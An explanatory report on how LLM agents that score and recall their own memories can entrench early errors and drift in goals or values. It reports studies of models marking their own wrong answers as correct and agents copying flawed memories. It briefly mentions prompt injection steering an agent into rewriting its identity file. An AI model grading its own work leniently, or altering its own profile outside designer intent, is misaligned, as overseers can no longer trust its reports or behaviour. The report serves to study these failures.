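# Value drift in AI agents that score and retrieve their own memories

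## How an agent scores its own memories and recalls them by score

Some AI agents keep a lasting record of what they have done and seen, score each entry, and use the scores to decide which entries to reread later. The score may measure importance, success, emotional tone, or how well an event fits the agent's stated values. Often the same language model assigns the scores and acts on the memories. What the agent recalls affects its next action, and the agent then scores and stores a record of that action too. This cycle, the write-back loop, raises the questions of whether an early mistake persists because the agent keeps recalling it, and whether a long run of such recalls can change what the agent pursues or refuses without anyone intending it.

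### Why an agent needs memory outside the model

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a continuation. An LLM agent is a program in which the model chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reads the results before choosing again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into the model and a "harness", which is ordinary code that writes the model's input, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

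The division matters for memory because the model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's weights (the numbers set in training). A chatbot seems to remember the last question because the harness has pasted the earlier conversation into the new prompt. Anything that has to last from one session to the next therefore needs persistent memory, which is a file or database outside the model.

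*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) gives four reasons for a separate memory, even though some models now accept one or two million tokens (word fragments) at once and the harness could in principle paste in everything. First, models tend to lose information in the middle of a long input. Second, re-reading a full history on every turn takes time and money. Third, systems that recall facts almost perfectly on conversational tests can drop to 40–60% when they have to use the same facts in a task such as web navigation, though this is as much about how to test memory as about why it is needed. Fourth, facts go out of date. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon, a plain log holds both addresses, and the system needs a way to handle the old one.

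*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides a memory system's work into three operations. Formation creates candidate memories from what has just happened, which may include tool outputs, reasoning and the agent's evaluations of itself. Evolution merges, corrects or discards entries. Retrieval selects a few of them for the current decision. The agent's action a is then a function of its current observation o, the retrieved memories m and the task Q: a = π(o, m, Q). Within a task, Q normally stays fixed, but m can change with every round. An agent can therefore come to act differently even if its weights and instructions never change, and any drift of the kind this report covers would have to enter through m.

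### Matching text by similarity

To retrieve memories, the harness needs to measure how relevant each stored entry is to the present situation. The usual method starts with an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, it gives 0. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that researchers in document search formalised the measure in the 1970s, using weighted word counts instead of the learned vectors in today's systems.

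The simplest agent memories retrieve by similarity alone. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, the agent stores past tasks with the way it carried them out, and for each new task it recalls the K most similar pairs, none of which are rated. Because similarity reflects only subject matter, a botched train booking matches a new request for a train as well as a successful one does. Scores are one way to make recall depend on something besides subject matter.

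### The Generative Agents formula

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that made self-assigned scores familiar. They built a small simulated town with twenty-five characters, each run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Every character had a "memory stream", a list of plain-English entries that recorded when each entry was created and last retrieved. When a character had to act, the program ranked the whole stream on three measures.

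The model assigns each memory's importance score. When a new entry arrives, the model receives a one-line description of the event and is told to rate its "poignancy" from 1 to 10, where 1 is something like brushing one's teeth and 10 is something like a break-up. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. The model gives this score once, when the entry is written and before the event has had any consequences, though some later designs revise it after use. The model is told to rate how moving the event is, not whether the entry is true or will be useful.

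A memory's recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved it. A memory keeps about 0.89 of its recency after a day without retrieval and about 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval restores the full score, no matter how old the event is.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and a description of the current situation.

The three measures come on different scales, so the program rescales each of them: it subtracts the lowest value among the memories and divides by the distance between lowest and highest. The lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It then adds them up, each with a weight of 1:

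score = recency + importance + relevance

The top-ranked entries that fit go into the model's prompt. The rating can greatly affect which entries these are. For example, if three memories X, Y and Z are equally recent, recency can be left out of the sum.

| Memory | Relevance (rescaled) | Importance (rescaled) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 (0.50) | 9 (1.00) | 1.50 |
| Y | 0.90 (1.00) | 3 (0.25) | 1.25 |
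| Z | 0.50 (0.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0.00 |

Y would rank first on similarity alone, but with the ratings included, X beats it by 1.50 to 1.25. If the model had rated X at 4 instead of 9, X would still have the highest importance of the three, so its total would stay at 1.50. But Y's importance would rise to 0.67, and Y would win by 1.67 to 1.50. At a rating of 5, the two would tie. While X has the highest importance, raising its rating lowers Y's total and leaves X's unchanged. The formula doesn't check whether the event deserved a 9.

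Recency can then make X's lead harder to reverse. Suppose the prompt has room for only one memory, and X is chosen. When the same situation comes up again, X has the latest retrieval time, so its rescaled recency is 1 and the others' is 0. X now leads Y by 2.50 to 1.25. Lowering X's rating to 4 would no longer put Y ahead, because X would still lead by 2.50 to 1.67. These figures are for a store with three entries. In a store of thousands with a wide spread of ages, one recall would give a memory a much smaller advantage.

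Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters, and they tested believability by interviewing the characters and watching the town for two days of game time. Removing memory, reflection or planning made the characters less believable. The most common errors included failing to retrieve the relevant memory and adding invented details to real ones. A two-day test of believability cannot show whether the characters' ratings of their own memories were right, or whether their aims would shift over months.

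### How far later systems still use it

Accounts of current practice conflict. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use the 2023 scheme. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, describe production systems as ranking by similarity alone or by recency alone, and *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) likewise treats equal weights for all memories as the convention. The systems that Sheverev and colleagues list vary. Mem0, a popular open-source framework, ranks by relevance, importance and recency. Others rely on graphs of dated facts, on notes that the model rewrites as new ones arrive, or on a trained policy for adding and deleting entries. Self-rated importance is probably common but far from universal, and arguments about its dangers apply only to agents that use it.

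Systems also combine the numbers in different ways. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* multiplies a memory's similarity by its weight instead of adding the two, so a wholly irrelevant memory scores zero however important it is. Among memories of similar relevance, though, multiplication can give the rating more influence than addition does. If the weight is a tenth of the rating, X in the example scores 0.63 and Y scores 0.27. If X's rating drops to 4, X still scores slightly higher than Y, at 0.28.

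In some systems, the score also affects which entries stay readily available. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source agent projects but did not run it. One project is Ombre Brain, a memory component in which every entry has an importance score and emotional ratings. Entries fade with time unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled, and faded entries go to an archive. Feng and colleagues point out that a detail the user wanted kept may fade, while a moment the user would rather forget may persist because it was intense.

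Some evidence also suggests that agents use their stored memories unevenly. In the multi-agent systems studied in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), the most-used 10% of memories accounted for between 21.1% and 62.0% of all uses, depending on the setting. A self-reinforcing loop would produce this pattern, but so would a few memories being more useful than the rest. Usage counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

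### Importance, success, emotional tone and fit with values

"Score" covers labels that mean quite different things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

An importance label states how much an event matters. It is hard to check, because there is rarely a fact to check it against.

A success label states whether an attempt worked. In Reflexion, a 2023 system that Sheverev and colleagues describe, an evaluator scores each attempt, the model writes a short post-mortem, and the harness adds this text to the prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion keeps at most one to three post-mortems, because more of them gave the agent too much contradictory advice. Success can often be checked from outside, for example by running a test suite, but this advantage is lost when the agent only judges its own work.

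Labels for emotional tone record whether an experience was good or bad and how strongly. The feelings may be the user's. For example, the system in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) extracts attitudes from what the user says and stores a confidence for each of positive, negative and neutral, along with a strength. These labels are guesses about another person, but labels for the agent's own likes and dislikes have nothing outside the agent to be compared with.

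A value-fit label scores how well a memory matches a stored statement of the agent's values. Of the four labels, it is the most directly relevant to value drift, because it makes the agent more likely to recall memories that agree with that statement.

Chen and Cheng replace a separate importance rating with a single number that combines seven factors, including success, emotional tone and fit with values. Their value function is a weighted sum, V(m) = w₁f₁(m) + … + w₇f₇(m), where each factor f lies between 0 and 1 and an optimiser finds the weights by trial and error.

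| Factor | How Chen and Cheng define it | Active in their test on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | Strength of feeling in the wording | Yes |
| Goal relevance | Similarity to the agent's current goal | Yes |
| Self/user relevance | Similarity to the average of the user's messages | Yes |
| Reliability | User's statements rank above the model's | Yes |
| Value alignment | Match to a stored profile of values | No |
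| Task utility | Contribution to task success, as an LLM judges it | No |
| Usage history | r/(1+r), where r counts past retrievals | No |

V(m) affects how thoroughly the agent encodes a memory, how high the memory ranks in retrieval, and how soon the agent forgets it. The agent first forgets the memories with the highest forgetting scores. A memory's forgetting score is age^0.7 / ((1 + r)(1 + βV)), where age is in days, r is the number of times the agent has retrieved the memory, and β sets how strongly value protects it. Past retrievals therefore affect the score both through V and directly through r. Even if V is the same, a memory that the agent has retrieved nine times has a tenth of the forgetting score of an equally old memory that it has never retrieved.

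In their real-data test, Chen and Cheng used 479 long chat histories. They kept the top 30% of messages by score and counted how many of the messages needed for a later question survived. Learned weights kept 77.0% of them, equal weights 65.7%, the best single factor 51.8% and recency 36.8%, compared with 30% by chance. A combined score is clearly better than recency at deciding what to keep. The test also shows how hard it is to judge in advance which memories will be needed. When the scorer had the later question, similarity to that question alone preserved 97.9% of the needed messages, but the figure fell to 28.6%, no better than chance, when it could compare messages only with the topic of the ongoing session. A model that rates an event when it records it doesn't have the later question either.

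The test is less useful for studying drift because Chen and Cheng held value alignment, task utility and usage history at zero, and these are the factors most likely to feed a loop. No agent acted on the surviving memories, either. In a smaller test on artificial data, they included value alignment as a deliberate distraction, with high scores for sixteen useless recent memories but not for four useful old ones. Equal weights kept 62% of the useful memories. The learned weights kept all of them, with the weight on value alignment cut to 0.09. Scoring memories for value alignment can therefore promote the wrong ones, at least when the data is arranged that way. An optimiser can correct for this if it has the right answers to learn from, but an agent at work seldom has them.

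A case study in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook isolates the effect of the emotional label in a simulated café with three characters. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with the same personality description, and Bernard is their moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve has the 2023 memory design. Dolores has the same design plus a bias towards bad experiences, modelled on the psychological finding that people remember insults longer than compliments. Her retrieval score has a fourth term for the strength of the feeling, scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 1.5 if the feeling is negative. Praise of strength 0.8 adds 0.8 to the score, a rebuke of the same strength adds 1.2, and a neutral event adds nothing. In the example above, if Y were a rebuke of strength 0.5 and X were neutral, Y would score higher, at 2.00 to X's 1.50.

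The chapter describes the bias inconsistently. In the text, negative memories get higher importance scores when the agent stores them, but in the formula they get a separate bonus at retrieval. The difference matters because importance scores also trigger reflection in the 2023 design. The case study is a course exercise, and van Duijn and colleagues state that the bias has measurable effects but report no figures. The design is still useful because the two characters have the same description and the same manager, so if they come to treat him differently, the weighting of memories is the most likely cause.

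### Reflection

In a reflection step, the agent reads its memories and writes general conclusions from them. Park and colleagues' program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times per game day. Higher ratings make an agent draw conclusions about itself more often, since a model whose ratings average 3 reaches the threshold after about fifty events, and one whose ratings average 6 reaches it after about twenty-five.

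The program gives the model the 100 latest entries, and the model generates three broad questions that they could answer. The program uses each question as a query to retrieve memories by the usual formula. The model then writes a few insights, citing the entries that support each one, and the program saves them in the stream as new memories. One character, Klaus, had entries about reading and writing on gentrification, and the model inferred from them that he was dedicated to his research.

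Reflections improve the agent's answers. When asked who Klaus would spend an hour with, the version without reflections picked a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, while the version with them picked a fellow researcher. Reflections also add conclusions about the character to the memory store, where these conclusions compete for recall with the events behind them. Later reflections may build on earlier ones, so a mistaken conclusion can serve as evidence for the next. Someone could use the citations to trace the mistake back.

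Reflection is one form of consolidation, in which an agent merges, summarises or rewrites what it has stored. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe consolidation as the step that turns records of single episodes into general facts and reusable skills. They regard the resulting loop, which worries other researchers, as how agents improve from their own experience and as the main purpose of having a memory.

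### Identity profiles

Many agents also keep an identity profile, a stored description of their values, limits, personality and goals. In the 2023 town, each character's first memories came from a paragraph about that character. In the café exercise, every prompt includes a fixed personality description.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, stores this material in several files. According to *ASTELD* (2026), SOUL.md holds its personality and behavioural guidelines and MEMORY.md holds its accumulated knowledge, both plain-text files that the program loads into the model's input at startup. The first version of the identity comes from the user. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an agent of this type asks prepared questions on installation and uses the answers to set its name, style and preferences.

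An ordinary memory must rank highly enough to be recalled, but the profile is always present, so one altered sentence in it can affect every later decision. Who may alter it is an important design choice, and practice varies widely. The game-playing agent of *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has a SOUL.md file whose last line is an instruction not to modify it. In the simulation *MicroVerse* (2026), a reflection may end with the agent revising its own profile. Feng and colleagues found two projects in which the agent keeps revisable memories about itself. Leon, an assistant, keeps a first-person account of its learned service habits. Pulse, a companion, stores separate accounts of itself, the user and how the two get on. Once any of these has gone 30 days without a change, the prompt includes an instruction to rework it, and after 90 days the prompt puts more weight on growth.

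Telling an agent not to edit a file protects the file less than blocking the edit in code. Feng and colleagues observed across their projects that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or only a prompt enforces it. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an attacker can also use prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent reads) to steer an agent with write access into editing its own SOUL.md.

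### Entrenchment, drift and ordinary learning

Three terms describe what may go wrong. Entrenchment means an early error or leaning becomes harder to displace because the agent keeps recalling and reusing it. Goal drift means an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned objective. Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent favours or refuses that its designers did not intend and new evidence does not justify.

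Suppose an agent books travel for a small firm, with instructions to find the cheapest fare and to ask before spending more than a set amount. In its first week, an airline's website fails, and the agent records the airline as unreliable with an importance of 9. If the agent still avoids the airline a year later because it keeps retrieving this record, even though the site has long since been working, the error has become entrenched. If it begins to choose flights by how smoothly the booking goes, at higher fares, its goal has drifted. If it gradually stops asking before large purchases in every kind of task, though nobody has changed the rule, its values have drifted.

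These three can occur separately. A wrong belief about an airline may persist for years without changing the agent's aims, and an agent with no persistent memory may drift from its objective during one long session. Evidence for one of the three is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others, although an entrenched record could well contribute to a drift in goals or values.

All three differ from legitimate learning, which also changes behaviour but is meant to. A change is legitimate if the designers intended it or the evidence supports it, however large or permanent it is. An agent that replaces Berlin with Lisbon after the user moves is working properly, as is the booking agent that stops using an airline that has closed down or prefers trains because the firm told it to.

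Both conditions can be hard to apply. The makers of Pulse intend it to revise its account of itself, but they don't necessarily intend every revision, and a prompt for growth after 90 days applies even if nothing has happened to warrant growth. It can also be hard to tell whether the evidence justifies a change. A booking agent that becomes more cautious after several bad purchases may be learning from them. But if only five of its hundred purchases were bad and its memory keeps bringing up those five, its caution is based on real events but doesn't reflect its overall record. To judge whether the change is justified, one would have to compare what the agent recalls with everything it has stored and whatever it failed to store.

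## The case that self-assigned scores entrench early mistakes

An agent that copies what it recalls and grades the results generously could entrench its early mistakes, even if it never goes badly wrong at any single step of the write-back loop. If each step slightly favours whatever came first, an accident in the agent's first week could still shape what it does a year later. Simple probability theory shows how this might happen. Several experiments are also relevant, but each tests only one or two of the steps.

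### A toy model of habit

Suppose a travel-booking agent can look up fares on either of two equally good websites, A and B. It has a habit of using each site, and each habit starts with a score of 1. For every booking, the agent recalls one habit with a probability proportional to its score, follows it, and adds 1 to that score. The agent is equally likely to use either site for the first booking. If it uses A, the scores become 2 and 1, and the chance that it uses A for the second booking rises to two-thirds.

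All splits of the bookings between the two sites are equally likely, whereas coin flips tend to even out between heads and tails. The chance that A gets both of the first two bookings is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. B has the same chance, which leaves 1/3 for one booking each. In general, any particular order of n bookings in which A gets k has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n+1) for every k.

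In the long run, A's share of the bookings settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In half of all runs, one site therefore ends with over three quarters of the bookings, although neither site is better. The first few bookings largely determine that value. The first one moves A's share of the total score from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The site booked first ends with the larger share in three quarters of runs.

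An agent that always recalls the top-scoring entry does worse than one that recalls entries in proportion to their scores. After the first booking the scores are 2 and 1, so the agent picks the same site again, which widens the lead, and this repeats for every later booking in every run. With proportional recall, the site that lost the initial coin toss has only a 2% chance of still being untried after 99 bookings. Under the top-scorer rule the agent never tries that site, so it wouldn't find out even if the site became much better. Many real systems are closer to the top-scorer rule, although their rankings also count relevance, which varies from task to task and gives other entries a chance of being recalled.

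So far the model has left out quality. Suppose a habit gains a point only when the booking succeeds, and that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%. With proportional recall, A's share then heads towards 100%. B's score grows roughly as A's score raised to the power 60/90, so when A has reached 1,000, B will be at about 100, depending on luck. Accurate scores therefore correct an unlucky start, at least if recall is proportional. Entrenchment requires scores that fail to separate good outcomes from bad ones, either because the outcomes don't differ in quality or because the agent grades them poorly.

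Some real systems use almost the same arithmetic as the toy model. In *MemoryBank* (2023), Zhong, Guo and colleagues gave each memory a strength S that starts at 1 and rises by 1 at every recall. Retention is e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the last recall. After three days without a recall, retention is 5% for a memory that the agent has never recalled and 55% for one that it has recalled four times. A companion program described in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) follows the same rule and deletes memories whose retention falls too low. In both systems, strength affects how long a memory is kept but not its odds of being recalled while it is stored. The system in *MEMOIR* (2026) is closer to the toy model because it raises a memory's importance after use, although it also gives a bonus to memories it has rarely shown.

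### Whether one accident becomes a lesson

In the toy model, everything starts from a coin toss. For a real agent, the equivalent would be writing down the wrong lesson after a sound decision fails by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this step on eleven mostly recent models, using a protocol fixed in advance.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used the better tool and it failed with a temporary error. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, a report of the failure, and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced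 the lesson. The lesson added no information about the tools, so an ideal reader would have ignored it.

Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Most of the effect came from tasks whose record didn't state that failures were independent. In those tasks, a model might reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was still broken, so not all of the 11.6% is clear error.

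In the opposite case, where the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect. Models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This result fits the toy model poorly, because in that model every use strengthens a habit. It better fits the example of the unreliable airline, in which one bad experience drives the agent away from a good option. An error of avoidance is also harder to notice, because an agent that avoids a tool collects no new evidence about it. However, Nakayashiki tested one lesson that a model read once, with no retrieval and no accumulation over time.

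### Agents copy what they recall

An error can spread only if the agent acts on what it retrieves. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. The paper calls this experience-following and reports it in three agents: one that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one that plans a few seconds of driving, and one that identifies types of network attack.

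The pattern alone proves little, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. In a better test, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compares the ordinary driving agent with a copy that retrieved the same examples for each task, but with the correct trajectory in place of the one the agent had produced. The ordinary agent did worse from the start, and the gap widened over the run when it stored everything, or everything that a language model had approved. Only the content of the examples differed, so errors in memory were causing further errors.

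The same experiments compared four rules for adding memories, each starting from the same store of 100 or 180 records. The figures are the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent adds to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
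| What matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every memory than when they added none, and the third did about the same. Storing only the memories that a language model approved helped a lot with patient records, but the driving agent did worse this way than when it added none. The quality of the judging also affected how well deletion worked. When the network agent deleted memories that had led to poor results, its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% if it judged those results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% if a language model judged them.

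These agents saw no scores, so copying doesn't depend on a high rating. Scores only determine which memories stay in the store. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the copying pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Rewriting memories can compound errors in a similar way. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that early summaries anchor later ones. They found that a memory store the agent keeps rewriting can end up worse than having no memory.

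### Agents approve their own wrong answers

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, by Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), contains the most direct evidence on self-assigned scores. They had models answer factual questions, grade each answer without seeing the correct one, and store the answer with its grade. They then checked the answers and measured what they call leniency, the share of wrong answers that the model had marked as correct.

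Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini 54%, and the full GPT-5.4 41%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they didn't check the answers in exactly the same way each time. All three models are also behind the current leaders, and later models may mark fewer of their wrong answers as correct.

Leniency depends on the questions as well as the model. In one bank of 300 answers by Haiku, 144 had a passing grade, but only 15 of those were right. At least 45% of the wrong answers therefore passed, well above the 31% reported for the same model. On BIRD, a benchmark where an agent turns questions into SQL database queries, the self-grader passed 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. Re-grading by other language models helped little with the factual answers, because the stronger models tended to make the same mistakes.

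Applying the BIRD figures to the toy model shows the effect of lenient grading. Site A still succeeds in 90% of bookings and B in 60%, but a booking now earns a point whenever the agent passes it, which happens for 90% of successful bookings and 76% of failed ones. A earns a point 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 88.6% of the time it is used, and B 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 84.4%. When A's score reaches 1,000, B's will be around 720 instead of 100. The better site still wins eventually, but the grades carry so little information that the first few bookings may matter more than quality for a very long time.

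Asadolahi and colleagues define a memory's inflation as b = r − U, where r is the grade it received and U is its true worth, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the whole problem the Echo Gap, which requires both that wrong memories have positive inflation on average and that the agent reuses the most inflated of these most often. Poor grading meets only the first condition, and if the agent never used the grades, the only result would be a mislabelled archive.

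### Retrieval and trust

Asadolahi and colleagues define a memory's influence as the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. An inflated grade can increase a wrong memory's influence by raising either factor.

In the retrieval channel, a memory with score Q gets a weight of e^(Q/T), and its chance of retrieval is its share of the total weight. A low temperature, T, concentrates retrieval on the highest scores. Suppose T is 0.25 and a bank holds 90 right memories, each with a score of 1, and 10 wrong ones. Each right memory has a weight of e^4, about 54.6. If the agent grades honestly, each wrong memory scores 0 and has a weight of 1, so together the wrong memories get 10/(10 + 4,914), or 0.20%, of retrievals. If the agent inflates their scores to 0.5, each has a weight of e^2, about 7.39, and together they get 73.9/(73.9 + 4,914), or 1.48%,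 about 7.3 times as much.

The general formula for W wrong and R right memories is

A = e^(b/T) × (W + R·e^(1/T)) / (W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T))

and A can never exceed e^(b/T), which is 7.39 in this case.

Even after a 7.3-fold increase, the wrong memories get only 1.5% of retrievals, though they make up 10% of the bank. If the agent gave them full marks, they would get 10%. Inflation of this kind removes the protection that accurate scores would have given, but it doesn't lead the agent to prefer its mistakes over its successes. The multiplier can also mislead when the temperature changes. At a T of 0.1, inflation increases the wrong memories' share of retrievals almost 150 times, but that share is still less than 0.1%.

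The trust channel works even if the scores play no part in retrieval. The agent finds memories by similarity, sees the score next to each one, and relies more on those marked correct. If it gives a memory marked correct three times the weight of one marked wrong, marking a wrong answer correct triples that answer's influence.

For each of 1,534 questions in the BIRD benchmark, the agent retrieved the four most similar past cases with their grades, planned and wrote a query, graded the result and stored it. It erred 32% of the time when none of the four memories was a wrong answer with a passing grade, and 61% of the time when all four were. A straight line relating errors to such memories had a slope of 0.38 across all questions, and between 0.32 and 0.40 when easy, medium and hard questions were fitted separately.

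The slope probably overstates the effect of the memories. A question that resembles past failures may be hard in ways that three broad difficulty levels don't capture, for example because the database has confusing column names. The slope was even higher, at 0.44, when the researchers counted the eight most similar memories, though the agent had read only four of them. That may be noise, but it could also mean that having wrong answers among the similar memories is partly a sign of a hard question. The paper's correction method, LUCID, provides better evidence that grades matter, because it changed only the stored grades and raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%.

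### Where the loop settles

The BIRD measurements make it possible to work out how many wrong memories would build up. Let p be the share of trusted memories, meaning those with a passing grade, that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate is then

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

The self-grader passes 0.76 of wrong answers and 0.90 of right ones, so the wrong share among newly trusted memories is

q = 0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

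If memory had no effect on behaviour, e would stay at 0.32, and q would be 0.243/0.855, or 28%. But a bank in which 28% of trusted memories are wrong raises the error rate to 43%, and 39% of the next trusted memories are then wrong. Repeating the calculation gives 43%, then 44%, and the share levels off at about 45%. At the exact steady state, q equals p, which gives 0.0532p² − 0.5664p + 0.2432 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.448. In the actual run, Asadolahi and colleagues found that 42% of trusted memories were wrong.

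The loop settles because what the agent does depends only partly on memory. Even when shown four wrong memories, the agent got 39% of its answers right, and the self-grader passes right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones. Near the steady state, ten extra percentage points of wrong memories add fewer than four points to the wrong share of the next batch, so new entries dilute the excess. A bank that started entirely wrong would fall to 66% wrong, then 53%, then 48%. With the other three values unchanged, the whole bank would go wrong only if the slope reached 0.68, at which point an agent that saw only wrong memories would never get an answer right.

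This result is weaker than entrenchment in one respect. The share of the bank's trusted memories that are wrong ends at 45% wherever it starts, so an unlucky start has no lasting effect on that share. The calculation does not show whether the memories that are wrong at the end are the same ones that were wrong at the start.

The comparison with 28% also suggests a stronger feedback loop than the data support. An otherwise identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of the BIRD questions wrong. If the self-grader had passed its answers at the same rates, 43% of its trusted records would have been wrong even without feedback, slightly more than the observed 42%. The 28% figure describes an agent whose retrieved memories are always right, and it relies on an error rate measured on questions that may have been easier.

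The loop therefore does harm mainly by reducing how much the agent gains from memory. The agent scored 54.0% with self-graded memory and 52.4% without memory, so even a bank that was two-fifths wrong helped slightly more than it hurt. Perfectly clean memory might have raised the score well above 52.4%, although the easier questions make it hard to know by how much.

### When the facts change

A memory can also become wrong after the agent has stored it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a long record of success goes out of date. The agent chose tools for 160 tasks in four phases of 40. In the third phase, the choices that had worked before stopped working without warning.

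An agent with append-only memory, which keeps every record available for retrieval, did well until the reversal. It then succeeded on 21.0% of tasks during the reversal, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Repeating the test with real data files gave 20.3% and 29.8%.

A memory that overwrites old entries also scored 21.0% in the first version of the test. It replaced an entry only when a different choice succeeded. Failures didn't remove the old entry, and the agent kept failing as long as it followed that entry. This resembles the top-scorer rule in the toy model, where choosing the leading option keeps the agent from gathering the evidence that would displace it.

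According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good when ξη exceeds the benefit from the memories that are still correct, where ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated memory and η is the chance that it follows one it retrieves. For example, an agent that retrieves an outdated record for 80% of tasks and follows it half the time loses 40 percentage points, so its correct memories would have to add more than 40 for memory to help overall.

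A fixed program made the choices in these tests. A language model might have noticed the repeated failures and tried something else. A separate test did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It was right 58.3% of the time with every version of the facts in memory and 89.0% with only the latest. Outdated records can therefore mislead a language model too, though that test did not include a condition without memory. None of these agents rated its own memories. The tests show that keeping old successes available for retrieval hurts performance, and self-assigned scores would add to the harm only if they kept the old records ranked above the new ones.

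### From errors to preferences

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that have a right answer. Researchers could measure leniency because they could look up the facts, and Zhou and colleagues could see their agent fail because the tool returned an error. There is no right answer against which to check the agent's own likes and dislikes, so there is no U to subtract from r, and inflation is undefined.

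A user's preferences are an intermediate case, because the user can correct them. Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when fresh feedback contradicts a stored profile of the user. During this reversal, the append-only agent chose correctly 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the agent without memory. But the latest feedback still served as an answer key, and a fixed program again made the choices.

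The argument could be stronger for the agent's own preferences. On BIRD, the loop settled partly because right answers kept arriving and passed more often than wrong ones, but preferences have no such filter. The closest match is the first version of the toy model, which has two equally good habits. In that version, nothing pulls the habits' shares back to the middle, and early accidents are permanent.

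In the toy model, memory decides every choice, but a language model also has tendencies from its training. Suppose the agent ignores its memory one time in ten and picks by a default tendency that favours neither habit. With proportional recall, an early imbalance then shrinks, but the number of choices has to grow about a thousandfold for the expected imbalance to halve. If the agent ignores its memory half the time, a fourfold increase is enough. If its preferences followed memory only as loosely as the BIRD agent's errors did, with a slope of 0.38, it would take about a threefold increase. Under the top-scorer rule, the imbalance stays however long the agent runs, and an agent that ignores its memory one time in ten still gives the leading habit 95% of its choices.

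Much therefore depends on how strongly an agent's stored likes influence its later choices, but no published experiment seems to have varied only those likes and followed the agent over time. The nearest evidence is about how models treat their own earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models for the latitudes of cities, gave them advice from a supposed second model, and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it stuck to that answer more than the evidence warranted.

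This supports one step of the argument, that a visible record of a past choice makes the agent more likely to repeat it. But the experiments tested models that are now old, on factual questions within a single conversation. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent with both tendencies might keep its habits when left alone but give them up quickly when a user objects. Entrenchment would then be most likely in agents that run for long periods with little supervision.

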